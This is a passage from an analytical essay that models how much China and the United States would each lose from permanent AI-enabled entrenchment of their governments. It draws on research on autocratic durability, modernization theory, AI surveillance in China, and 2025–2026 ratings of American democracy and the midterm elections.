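*Identifying the Heterogeneous Impact of Highly Anticipated Events* (Borochin, Celik and colleagues, 2022) measured how large the error can be, using the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, the American tax reform of 2017. The study used option and share prices to estimate what investors had expected, and found that thirty days before the law passed, they already gave it a 95% chance. A conventional event study put the law's effect on the value of the companies in the sample at 0.68%. Allowing for anticipation raised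 the estimate to 12.36%, about eighteen times as large.

Their model has the same structure as the prior-expectation baseline. Suppose a company is worth 1 without the law and *s* with it, and investors think the law will pass with probability *q*. Its share price beforehand is *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*). When the law passes, the price changes by (1 − *q*) × (*s* − 1), apart from random noise, which is only a fraction 1 − *q* of the law's full effect, *s* − 1. Borochin and colleagues point out that someone who does not know *q* cannot tell a weak effect from a strong one that investors expected. Similarly, a measured loss of 19 could mean that China had little to lose, or that it had 38 to lose and people already saw a 50% chance of losing it.

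Prior expectations of an event can distort the ranking of its measured effects as well as their total. In Borochin and colleagues' simulations of 100 companies, the correlation between measured and true effects was 0.89 when the event had a 1% chance beforehand, 0.44 at 80% and 0.2 at 96%. The correlation fell because random movements in share prices obscured the small part of the effect that was not already priced in. China and the United States could change places even without this noise if people expected entrenchment more in one country than in the other.

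### When China's loss would be larger

On the expected path, China loses more if it has the better democratic prospects and the two AI regimes are equally bad. With *p* at 0.4 for the United States and 0.5 for China, the losses are 44 and 50. China could have the higher *p* even though the United States will probably hold its next election and China will not, because *p* covers a country's whole future. If that future lasts for centuries, a democratic lead of a few decades may count for little.

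China would also lose more if permanent rule there would be much worse than permanent rule in the United States. If *p* stays at 0.7 and 0.3, *e*(US) stays at 20 and *e*(China) is −10, China's loss is 58 + 10 = 68, against 62 for the United States. The ranking reverses once *e*(China) falls below −4, or below −40 on the frozen baseline.

This condition is demanding, because a negative *e* means a future worse than extinction, but it could be met. Forethought argues that a society under a permanent global dictator could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. On that view, two AI regimes could differ greatly, but that is no reason to expect the Chinese one to be worse.

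Many people do expect that. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a discussion among people who work on or follow AI risk, one participant reports that people who fear a Chinese victory in the AI race mainly worry that China would make much less of the far future than the United States would. Another doubts that all-powerful American rule would "look pretty either". *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a 2025 forum post, tentatively predicts fairly high average welfare under the Party but argues that such a future would miss most of its potential value. Such an *e* is low but positive, and would not reverse the ranking by itself. Both sources also concern control of the whole world's future, which is a larger question than who rules China.

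The worse permanent Party rule would be, the more China's own citizens would lose from it. Someone who thinks the Party is uniquely dangerous therefore has a reason to rate the Chinese loss higher.

The reason is weaker than it looks, because that person probably has a low opinion of the Party's ordinary rule too. Suppose both values are 30 lower than in the original example, so that ordinary autocracy in China is worth 10 instead of 40 and permanent AI autocracy there is worth −10 instead of 20. China's expected path falls from 58 to 37, and its loss rises from 38 to 47, which is still well short of the American 62. The loss rises by only 9 because most of the 30-point drop also lowers the baseline, through the years that China would have spent as an ordinary autocracy. Changing *e* reverses the ranking only if one believes that AI would make Chinese rule much worse than it already is.

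Smaller differences can change the ranking in combination, if the countries' prospects are modestly closer and the Chinese regime is modestly worse. If *p* were 0.5 in the United States and 0.4 in China, the gap would be only 6, and China would lose more once *e*(China) fell below 14. Neither country's future would have to be worse than extinction.

### Proportions and populations

The ranking can also change if loss is measured as a proportion of the baseline instead of in absolute terms. The proportional loss is 1 − *e*/*B*, where *B* is now the value of whichever baseline is in use. If *e* is positive and the same for both countries, the country with the better baseline loses the larger share. If *e* is zero for both, each loses 100%. If *e* is negative and the same for both, the country with the better baseline loses the smaller share.

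With *e* = −20 and frozen regimes, the United States loses 120 from a baseline of 100 (120%), and China loses 60 from a baseline of 40 (150%). The American loss is twice as large in absolute terms but smaller in proportion. The ranking also reverses on the expected path, but the proportional losses are closer, at about 124% for the United States and 134% for China.

Researchers who compare the health of rich and poor groups often face this conflict. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that when disease is declining in every group, inequality can grow in relative terms but not in absolute terms, and that reviews typically recommend presenting both. For entrenchment, the absolute figure seems the safer guide. Adding 30 to the value of every possible future would change every percentage but none of the absolute losses. A proportional loss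 therefore requires a judgement about how each future compares with extinction, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about China. A small baseline also inflates the percentage. If ordinary Chinese autocracy were worth only 5, the frozen loss at *e* = −20 would be 25 in absolute terms but 500% in proportional terms.

The comparison so far weights the two countries equally. Multiplying China's loss by more than 4 reverses the frozen ranking, since 4 × 20 = 80. On the expected path, a weight above about 1.6 (62 / 38) is enough. Weighting by population multiplies China's loss by about 4, which makes the frozen losses about equal and the expected-path loss much larger for China, at about 152 against 62. The American loss could again be larger if an entrenched American regime would do more damage abroad than a Chinese one, or if China's population shrank far enough over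 the centuries.

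## What would China otherwise have become?

The worked example used a *p* of 0.3 for China without justification, and the estimated loss depends heavily on that figure. With the same illustrative values, China would lose 23 if *p* were 0.05, barely more than on the frozen baseline, and 56 if *p* were 0.6, close to the American loss of 62. Nobody can measure *p*, but the record of similar regimes and what is known about China itself narrow the plausible range somewhat.

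### How long autocracies last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records when and how 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules that decide which group leaders come from, so a regime can end while autocracy continues. Iran, for example, has had no democratic period since 1925 but has had two regimes, one under the shahs and one under the clerics. The median regime lasted 14 years, while the median unbroken stretch of autocracy, as measured by the Polity index, lasted 28 years.

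The fall of a dictator usually does not lead to democracy. About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of those regimes gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

China fits Geddes and colleagues' definition of a dominant-party regime, in which a ruling party controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. Over the whole period they studied, such regimes gave way to another autocracy more often than to democracy. Democracy became a more likely outcome after the Cold War, and they expected it to follow about two in three breakdowns of dominant-party regimes, but only about half of breakdowns of personalist regimes, where one man has wide discretion over policy and appointments. Xi Jinping has moved China some way towards personalist rule by abolishing the presidential term limit and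 leaving the succession open.

The way a regime falls seems to matter even more. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgents or invasion gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences between these countries. Force played a part in more than 60% of dominant-party breakdowns, so we should not assume that a typical breakdown in China would be negotiated.

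These averages probably make the Communist Party look more fragile than it is. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, examines the 20 autocracies, out of 355 since 1900, that came to power through violent social revolution. Of these, 71% lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19% of the others. The difference remains after controlling for income, growth, oil wealth and type of regime. Levitsky and Way attribute it to the wars that revolutions provoke, because regimes that survive them emerge with a united elite, loyal security forces and no organised rivals.

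If a regime's chance of falling were the same every year, those survival figures would imply a yearly chance of about 1.1% for revolutionary regimes and 5.5% for the rest. At 1.1%, the Party would have about a 20% chance of losing power within twenty years and about a 67% chance within a century. If two-thirds of those falls led to democracy, the chance of a democratic transition in the next twenty years would be about 13%.

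The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the yearly chance stays constant. The generation that fought the revolution has died, and the unity that came from fighting together may be gone too. But very few revolutionary regimes have lasted long enough to show whether age weakens them. The Party has ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet Communists' 74, and by Levitsky and Way's dates only Mexico's ruling party lasted longer, at 85. Mexico's regime ended when the party lost an election. The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries, and the largest, Russia, soon returned to autocracy.

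### Whether wealth brings democracy

The main reason to expect China to be more likely to democratise than an average revolutionary regime is that it has become much richer. Modernization theory holds that industry, cities and schooling produce citizens who want self-government and know how to organise for it.

Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, reviews the long dispute over whether higher income leads countries to democratize. Adam Przeworski, Fernando Limongi and their co-authors found strong evidence that higher income stops democracies from reverting to dictatorship, but none that it turns dictatorships into democracies. When Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between countries, the estimated effect of income on democratization fell to almost zero. They argued that institutions more than 500 years old had produced both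 wealth and democracy in some countries and neither in others. Both groups focused mainly on 1950 to 2000. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes, followed by other researchers, found that income does predict democratization when the data go back to the mid-nineteenth century.

Treisman's estimates suggest why the studies disagreed. Income is almost unrelated to whether an autocracy will change in the coming year, but strongly related to whether it will change within twenty years. An autocracy with an income of $10,000 per person is 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to adopt at least minimally competitive elections within two decades. The difference in the likelihood of becoming a liberal democracy is only 23 points, and the margin of error just includes zero.

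Treisman thinks that development makes a country ready for democracy but that something else has to set off the change. The most general trigger is a change of leader, even when the old one leaves peacefully or dies naturally, and the effect is strongest in the new leader's early years. In the short run, fast growth makes democratization less likely because it keeps people content and pays for the police. Dictators can therefore look safer during a boom than they are. Income per person tripled under Suharto in Indonesia, and his rule looked steady in 1996, but protests forced him out two years later.

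If Przeworski and Limongi are right, China's growth is little help in predicting whether the Party will fall, although a democracy at China's level of income would probably survive. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, further growth will not by itself make democracy more likely, and China's prospects depend on much older institutions. Their theory gives little guidance about whether those institutions favor democracy, and Treisman calculates that colonial history and legal origins account for less than a fifth of the variation in today's regimes. If Boix, Stokes and Treisman are right, growth has improved China's chances of becoming a democracy, but the effect may not show until Xi leaves office. Treisman's version seems the most convincing, because it explains both the long-run link between income and democracy and the failure to find that link from year to year.

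China was not yet an exception to modernization theory when Treisman compared countries. Its income per person in 2016 was under $15,000, a level at which autocracy remains common. The only countries he found above about $25,000 were democracies, dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. China has grown since 2016 and has little oil per person, so its next twenty years will be a much harder test of the theory than its history so far.

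Taiwan and South Korea are the most encouraging precedents for a democratic China, since both grew rich under authoritarian governments and then became lasting democracies. *The Young and the Restless* (Gilley 2019) counts them among the Asian countries where the ruling elite itself led the change. Sceptics respond that American pressure and divisions at home pushed those elites to change, and that China has neither.

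South Korea and Taiwan also differed from China in the type of authoritarian regime they had, which seems at least as important. Generals had led South Korea's authoritarian governments, and military dictatorships are the type most likely to give way to democracy. The Kuomintang, which ruled Taiwan, was a dominant party like the Communists, but Levitsky and Way do not count its rule in mainland China as a revolutionary regime, because it did not try to remake society. Neither precedent therefore belongs, as China does, to the small group of revolutionary regimes, which have fallen about a fifth as often as the rest.

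Singapore is the precedent the Party would prefer. It is rich and well educated, has no oil wealth, and has remained moderately authoritarian. Treisman admits it is hard to reconcile with his theory. But Singapore is a single city, and no large country has yet followed its path. It also governs much less harshly than China does, so a China that copied Singapore would be considerably freer than it is now.

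### Forecasts that have come due

In 1996 Henry Rowen, of Stanford University, observed that, apart from oil exporters, every country with an income above $8,000 per person (at 1995 prices, adjusted for the cost of living) was rated at least "Partly Free" by Freedom House. China was on course to reach that income by about 2015, so he predicted that it would be Partly Free by then. A decade later, his *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* kept that date and predicted that China would be Free by 2025 if its economy and schooling continued to improve. Both dates have passed, and V-Dem still places China among the world's lowest-scoring countries.

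*The Longest March* (2018) reran Rowen's model and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030–35. If so, his dates were wrong even by his own theory, which has not yet been tested.

Bruce Gilley predicted in 2004 that China's transition to democracy would come around 2020, and no later than 2030. By 2019 he accepted that the regime was far more likely to survive than to democratise, though he still thought an attempt at democracy was as likely as it had been in 1989. He also expected members of the elite to press harder for Xi to retire as 2022 approached, which might create an opening for democracy, but Xi stayed in power.

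Others predicted collapse. Gordon Chang wrote in 2001 that the end of Party rule was inevitable and near, and American Diplomacy's *Is China Cracking Up* (2015) describes how he kept updating the timetable without changing the prediction. An argument in Hot Air's *Five ways China could become a democracy* (2013) relied on the fact that the three longest-lived one-party regimes had each entered a crisis about a decade before losing power, and that none had lasted more than 74 years, a mark the Party passed in 2023.

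This record of failed forecasts is decent evidence for treating China as a durable revolutionary regime, but not for concluding that it will never change. A regime with a 5.5% yearly chance of falling would survive the 25 years since Chang's book only about 25% of the time, while one with a 1.1% chance would survive them about 76% of the time. The Party's survival is therefore three times as likely at the lower rate. But its survival is hardly any evidence against a 1% yearly chance of falling, because even at that rate, a forecaster who expected a fall within two decades would usually have been wrong.

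### After Xi Jinping

If Treisman is right about leaders, China's chance of becoming freer is low while Xi rules and rises when he goes. Xi will be 74 at the next Party congress, due in autumn 2027, and 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) describes him as preparing for a fourth term without an heir. According to Newtalk's *分析：誰將接替習近平？* (2026), the commentator Deng Yuwen expects no recognised successor even then. Deng thinks Xi is more likely to rotate younger officials through important provinces to test them, because naming one man now would create a second centre of power if Xi means to rule until about 2037.

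Later events fit that view. On 24 November the authorities put Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, under investigation for suspected severe violations of discipline and law (Xinhua, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum*, notes that some observers had seen Chen as a promising successor to Xi, and argues that a dictator can neither neglect the succession nor tolerate an obvious successor.

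A disputed succession could open the way to democracy, as earlier forecasters expected economic growth to do. Nathan (2009), in *China Since Tiananmen*, thought the most likely route to a transition was a repeat of 1989, when widespread discontent, a catalytic event and a split in the leadership coincided. The absence of an heir makes a split more likely. But rivals for the leadership of a one-party state usually want to preserve it, and the Party has already survived several changes of leader, including the death of Mao. Fewer than one in four leadership changes in autocracies have led to democracy, and even that rate is probably too high for China, because it includes military and personalist regimes, which fall much more often.

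Specialists who discuss China's direction mostly expect little political liberalization. Lomanov (2023), of the Russian Academy of Sciences, compared Western experts' scenarios with Xi's statements and judged the chances of liberalization and democratization slim. David Shambaugh, an American scholar who in 2015 predicted serious trouble for the Party, also sees little chance that Xi will steer the country towards democracy, according to *The Great Fall of China*, Wasserstrom's review of Shambaugh's book. But both judgements are mainly about China under Xi, and *p* depends much more on what happens after him.

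### What AI has changed so far

The expected path without entrenchment should still include AI, because cameras and automated censorship can make ordinary autocracy harder to remove without making it permanent. If these tools lower *p*, they also lower the estimated loss from a later entrenchment.

The best-known evidence that facial-recognition AI reduces unrest in China is "AI-tocracy" (2023), in which Martin Beraja and colleagues compared unrest across the country with local governments' purchases of the technology. Unrest led to more purchases, and those purchases reduced later unrest. Their data predate the largest recent test, the protests of November 2022 against the zero-covid lockdowns, when crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper and some people made political demands.

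Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, use those protests to argue that prediction errors limit what surveillance can do. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. A low threshold flags innocent people, who resent it, while a high one misses real opponents. Because opponents are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one person in ten thousand is a genuine threat and the system judges 99% of people correctly. In a population of a million, it catches 99 of the 100 threats but also flags about 10,000 innocent people.

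China's Health Code app shows what such errors and abuses can do. During the pandemic it classed people as green, yellow or red, and confined some with little explanation or chance of appeal. In Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anger at pandemic controls contributed to the November demonstrations, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed the rules, while the police pursued some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

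Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the problem, because opponents will still be rare, citizens will change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials will still send false figures to Beijing. This is persuasive about the systems China has used so far, but less so about future ones. The example assumes 99% accuracy, which a second check can improve on. If an independent check of equal accuracy were run on everyone the first had flagged, about 100 innocent people would remain flagged alongside 98 real threats. Real checks would share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. But the practical obstacle to checking so many people has been a shortage of human analysts, which more capable AI would relieve. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI already works well for tracking people the police have identified, and a regime may need little more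 than that to break up an organised opposition.

Incidents of public dissent in China have continued to rise despite one of the most sophisticated surveillance systems ever built, according to Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. They think AI helps governments that are still becoming autocratic more than it helps consolidated autocracies such as China, where neighbourhood committees and local police already did much of the watching. If so, AI may have lowered China's *p* less than we would expect from its surveillance system.

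However, rising protest is weak evidence that Party rule is in danger. Many of the protests concern unpaid wages, land seizures or pollution, and the protesters often want a local official to pay them or reverse a decision. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance may be preventing some dissent, and the number of protests that occurred does not show how many were prevented. Crowds also do not decide most of what matters for *p*. Transitions lead to democracy most reliably when insiders agree to them, and neither the facial-recognition study nor the protest counts show whether AI makes insiders more or less likely to agree.

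### Looser rule without elections

China could also become freer without becoming a democracy. Shambaugh's book describes four possible futures for the country, which are a return to something like Mao's rule, the present "hard" authoritarianism, a softer version, and a semi-democracy resembling a very large Singapore. He counts the 1980s and the years from 1992 to 2007 as soft. Those periods cover about half the time since Mao died, so softer rule has much stronger precedent in China than democracy does. According to PRIO, whose journal reviewed the book, his main argument is that China will not be able to sustain hard authoritarianism, even though its leaders prefer it.

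Movements towards or away from democracy often stop partway. Our World in Data (2026) describes a V-Dem dataset of 680 such episodes between 1900 and 2019, of which about 32% ended in a change of regime. This figure combines movement in both directions and includes democracies that became more democratic and autocracies that became more autocratic, so it is not the success rate of liberalization. But it suggests that a forecast with only two outcomes, democracy or the present system, leaves out much of what could happen.

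The formula for the expected path uses a single value for ordinary autocracy, *a*, which was 40 in the example. Suppose instead that hard rule is worth 40 and soft rule 55, and that China would spend half of its non-democratic years under each. With *p* at 0.3, China's loss rises from 38 to about 43. With *p* at 0.1, it rises from 26 to about 33. Softer rule adds more to the loss when democracy is unlikely, because China then spends more time under one-party rule. The frozen baseline may therefore be wrong even if Chinese democracy is close to impossible.

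### A range for *p*

The evidence on regimes can be turned into a rough value of *p* for the next hundred years. Let *h* be the yearly chance that Party rule ends, *f* the share of such endings that lead to democracy, and *T* the number of years. If whatever replaces the Party then lasts for the rest of the period,

*p* = *f* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*hT*)) / (*hT*)]

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the value of permanent AI autocracy. The term in brackets is the average share of the period that remains after the Party falls. The table gives *p* for several combinations.

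| Yearly chance that Party rule ends | One in five endings lead to democracy | Half do | Two-thirds do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1.1% (revolutionary regimes) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 5.5% (other autocracies) | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The bottom row is hard to defend after 77 years of Party rule. The left-hand column assumes that the Party falls to force, which is possible but too pessimistic as an average. A *p* from about 0.1 to 0.4 seems defensible, most likely around 0.2 or 0.25, so the 0.3 in the worked example was slightly high. With the original illustrative values, this range gives a Chinese loss of 26 to 44.

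The calculation leaves out two possibilities. A Chinese democracy might fail, which would lower *p*, and an autocracy that replaced the Party might later give way to democracy, which would raise it. Income is a reason to choose a value above the middle of the range, particularly if China passes $25,000 per person and Xi's successor is weak. There are also two reasons to choose a value below the middle: better surveillance using AI could cut the yearly chance to 0.5% or less without making the regime permanent, and a Party able to entrench itself would probably have been stronger than average to begin with.

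The largest uncertainty is whether the end of Party rule would lead to democracy. With a 1.1% chance of Party rule ending each year, *p* is 0.26 if two-thirds of endings lead to democracy and 0.08 if one-fifth do. For *p* to fall to 0.08 with that share, *f*, held at two-thirds, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.25%, less than a quarter of the rate for revolutionary regimes.

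## What would the United States otherwise have become?

The frozen baseline assumes that American democracy will never fail. The worked example allowed for some chance of failure by giving the United States a *p* of 0.7, again without justification. With the same illustrative values, the American loss would be 74 if *p* were 0.9 and 50 if it were 0.5. Ten years ago most people would have chosen a figure close to 1. The American record since 2025 makes such a figure much harder to defend, although the elections of November 2026 partly restored the case for it.

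### How often established democracies fail

Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 have stayed Free since. A constant yearly risk of about 0.7% of losing the rating would produce that result. This figure probably overstates the usual risk to democracy in a country like the United States, because it includes poor and young democracies and because a country that loses its Free rating may still hold fair elections.

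Rich democracies have done better. In 1996 Adam Przeworski and his co-authors reported that no democracy since 1950 had fallen in a country with an income above $6,055 per person, the level of Argentina in the mid-1970s. The rich democracies of North America, Western Europe, Japan and Australasia have gone roughly 1,500 country-years since the early 1950s without a breakdown. If the risk were 0.2% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no breakdowns over that period, so the record cannot rule out a risk of that size. At that rate, a country would have about an 18% chance of losing its democracy within a century.

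These rates fit the United States less well than they seem to. Most of the other rich democracies were American allies, so their survival partly reflects American protection, which no one provides to the United States. Hungary is also an exception to the rule about income, since V-Dem classed it as an autocracy by the end of the 2010s although its income was well above Przeworski's threshold. American democracy may not be very old, either. Nord and colleagues note that most analysts date real democracy there from 1965, when the Voting Rights Act prohibited racial discrimination in voting. Nor does age reliably protect a democracy. Mauritius, one of Africa's longest-standing democracies, became an electoral autocracy in 2023, though it has since recovered.

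A bigger problem is that American democracy has already started to decline. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) cites a study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who found that wealth makes a democracy less likely to start declining but does not protect it once decline has begun. Only a fifth of the democracies that started to decline avoided a breakdown. *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, likewise calls Freedom House "too sanguine" about democracy's long-term future. Healthy rich democracies are therefore the wrong comparison if the United States is no longer one of them.

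### The latest readings

Three organisations published ratings of American democracy in 2026, and all three show a decline from 2024.

| Measure | Scale | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 (end of 2025) |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 (end of 2025) |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 (end of 2025) |
| Bright Line Watch, expert rating | 0 to 100 | 67 (November) | 60 (July 2026) |

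V-Dem typically has five or more experts score each feature of a political system, such as censorship or the independence of courts. The fall in its liberal index for the United States was the country's largest in a single year since 1789. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries followed a larger drop. The score after the fall is uncertain, but even the top of its likely range, 0.51 to 0.62, is far below the 2024 score.

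*Freedom in the World 2026* (Freedom House, 2026) gives the United States 32 out of 40 for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties. The total of 81 is the lowest since Freedom House began publishing such scores in 2002, and it has fallen by 12 points in two decades, under presidents of both parties. The latest drop, of 3 points, is mild compared with the one V-Dem reports.

V-Dem's liberal index fell further because it gives heavy weight to checks on the president. Nord and colleagues report that the score for Congress's ability to constrain the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61. V-Dem scores the quality of elections only in election years, so its 2025 figures still rely on the 2024 elections. The index could therefore rise or fall in the next edition.

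Bright Line Watch, which surveys several hundred political scientists at American universities, collects ratings more often. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026) shows that the average rating of American democracy fell to 53 in April 2025 and has since regained half of what it lost. The United States scores 60, the same as Mexico and well below Canada's 88. In the group's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), experts also rated imaginary countries. They gave a strong democracy 93 and an "illiberal" one, with partly compromised courts and elections, 47, which is closer to the American score.

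### Can the experts be trusted?

All these ratings depend on expert opinion, and the experts may share a bias. Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* makes a partisan version of this complaint, and notes that George Soros's Open Society Foundations help to fund V-Dem. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng make the argument more carefully. They looked at things anyone can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide decline that expert scores showed. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic while democracy stayed much the same.

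There is some evidence that the American surveys are too pessimistic. Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts for what it calls their "record of excess pessimism". Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus were also too pessimistic. They expected the experts to rate American democracy at 50 at the end of 2025, but the experts surveyed just before the American raid on Venezuela in January rated it at 60.

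But bias seems unlikely to explain the whole fall. Experts who scored out of dislike for the president would probably have marked everything down, but V-Dem recorded little or no change in freedom of association or the right to vote. Some of the evidence is also easy to count. Nord and colleagues report that President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, many on major issues, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor ones.

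In a commentary printed with the *Democracy Report*, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise the report's "inflated language" and call the boundaries between its regime types arbitrary. They think it matters little that the United States has crossed the line from liberal to electoral democracy. But they stand by the data and call the American decline "the big story" of the year.

### Has the United States already stopped being a democracy?

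Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, whose work on revolutionary regimes helped to estimate China's prospects, have argued that the United States is moving towards competitive authoritarianism. In such a regime, opposition parties run in elections and can win, but the government uses prosecutors, regulators and other parts of the state to give itself an unfair advantage. Nord and colleagues report that Levitsky now considers the American regime a type of authoritarianism.

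A good deal of evidence supports the claim. Trump publicly told his attorney general to prosecute his political enemies, and 96% of the experts in Bright Line Watch's winter survey considered this a threat to democracy. He also issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents, and the Justice Department sued 24 states that refused to hand over election records and voter lists.

The most obvious reply to Levitsky and Way is that courts have blocked some of these attempts. Four federal judges ruled that the orders against law firms were unconstitutional, and others stopped much of an executive order that would have changed how states run elections. When Bright Line Watch asked experts in July 2026 which description best fitted the country, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks, which is close to Levitsky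 and Way's description. Among the public, 32% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats chose unfair elections. They probably had different reasons, because only a quarter of Republicans think American elections are free of pervasive fraud. Trump has encouraged the belief that fraud is pervasive, and most experts reject it.

The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted that the midterm elections of November 2026 would follow the normal pattern, in which voters punish an unpopular president's party. She called this "falsifiable optimism" because the result could prove her wrong. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she says that she had been too cautious. Redrawn districts failed to protect the governing party. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, at about 49% according to *The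 2026 US Midterms* (Kenworthy 2026).

Most voters also trusted the count. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) found that nearly everyone who voted for Democratic candidates, and 81% of those who voted for Republicans, felt confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately. Political scientists interviewed in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) saw the election as a victory for democracy. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, McFaul (2026) expects that any new attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions will fail.

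Governments in competitive authoritarian regimes sometimes lose elections, so an opposition victory does not by itself refute Levitsky and Way. Scheppele (2026) compares the midterms with Viktor Orbán's recent defeat in Hungary, where he had rigged the rules so that rural votes counted two or three times as much as urban ones. The ordinary conduct of the American election is better evidence than its result. It suggests the contest was still fair enough for the country to count as an electoral democracy, which is the definition that matters for *p*.

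The midterms reveal much less about checks on the president, where most of the decline took place. A hostile Congress can investigate him and refuse him money, but he keeps the pardon power and control of the Justice Department. The Supreme Court has also removed the legal protections of the heads of independent agencies. Grossman (2026), in *Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding*, expects the decline to get worse before it ends. Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, thinks that elections still hold leaders to account but that most of the repair remains to be done.

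Much depends on who wins the 2028 presidential election. Experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch before the midterms expected American democracy to rate 72 in 2032 if a Democrat won, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement won, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement won.

### How often decline reverses

Other countries have often reversed autocratization around elections like this one. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed about 70% of the episodes in the current worldwide wave, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. Reversal was more likely where courts, legislatures and election officials could still restrain the government, and where a united opposition had the support of an active civil society and sustained peaceful protest. The United States has most of these advantages.

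This 70% is compatible with Boese and colleagues' finding that only a fifth of declining democracies avoid breakdown, because the two figures count different things. When a democracy collapses and later returns, Boese and colleagues count a breakdown, while Nord and colleagues count a reversal. Nord and colleagues also count reversals that never reach democracy. Seven of the ten countries they list as now recovering are currently democracies, but the list also includes Thailand, which has been an autocracy throughout.

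Recoveries can also be partial or brief. In 2023 Poland voted out the party responsible for its decline, but its 2025 score was still below its 2015 score because some of that party's changes have proved hard to undo. Zambia had restored democracy by 2022, after an opposition candidate won the presidency, but by 2025 it was an autocracy again under the same president. In a 2025 article, Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr call democratic resilience a "myth" because so many recoveries do not last.

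The United States' score on V-Dem's liberal index fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, recovered only to 0.79 by 2023, and then fell to 0.57. A reasonable forecast would therefore allow for repeated declines and recoveries. Under such a forecast, a *p* near 1 is too high, but a *p* near 0 is also implausible because a country that loses its democracy can regain it.

### Would democracy survive AI without a power grab?

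The record so far comes from a world where governments need people to work and fight. AI could end that dependence even if nobody used it to seize power, and several writers think democracy would then decline.

Ben Garfinkel's essay "Is Democracy a Fad?" starts from how rare democracy has been. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of hundred years but lost it as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states. Two centuries is not long for a social trend. Witch-hunting, for example, spread quickly in Europe in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

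By itself this shows little, because other trends have lasted, including the spread of Christianity, Islam and states. Nobody seems to have counted how many trends reversed after lasting two centuries. Garfinkel's argument therefore depends more on why democracy spread when it did.

He uses Acemoglu and Robinson's theory about the interests of elites. Landowners had good reason to fear democracy, since poor voters could divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from the schools that voters wanted. Refusing democracy also became riskier, because workers in cities could riot or strike, and governments needed ordinary men for their armies.

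Automation would undo these changes. Strikes and riots would lose their force, as 80,000 Hours argued they would under a dictator. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because people living on welfare might vote for heavy redistribution and would no longer contribute to economic growth in return. Garfinkel concludes that democracy will probably recede over the next several centuries, although he has little confidence in any theory of why it arose.

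The best reply is that this theory mainly explains why elites *grant* democracy, and Americans already have it. To end it, someone would have to stop holding elections or ignore the results, and rich people do not gain the power to do that merely because they no longer benefit from voting. Pensioners have great influence in American politics although most no longer work. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, which needs few workers, and it still scores among the highest in the world on both V-Dem and Freedom House. But neither example shows what would happen if nobody's labour mattered, because Norway needs workers for almost everything else and pensioners live among people whose labour the state still needs.

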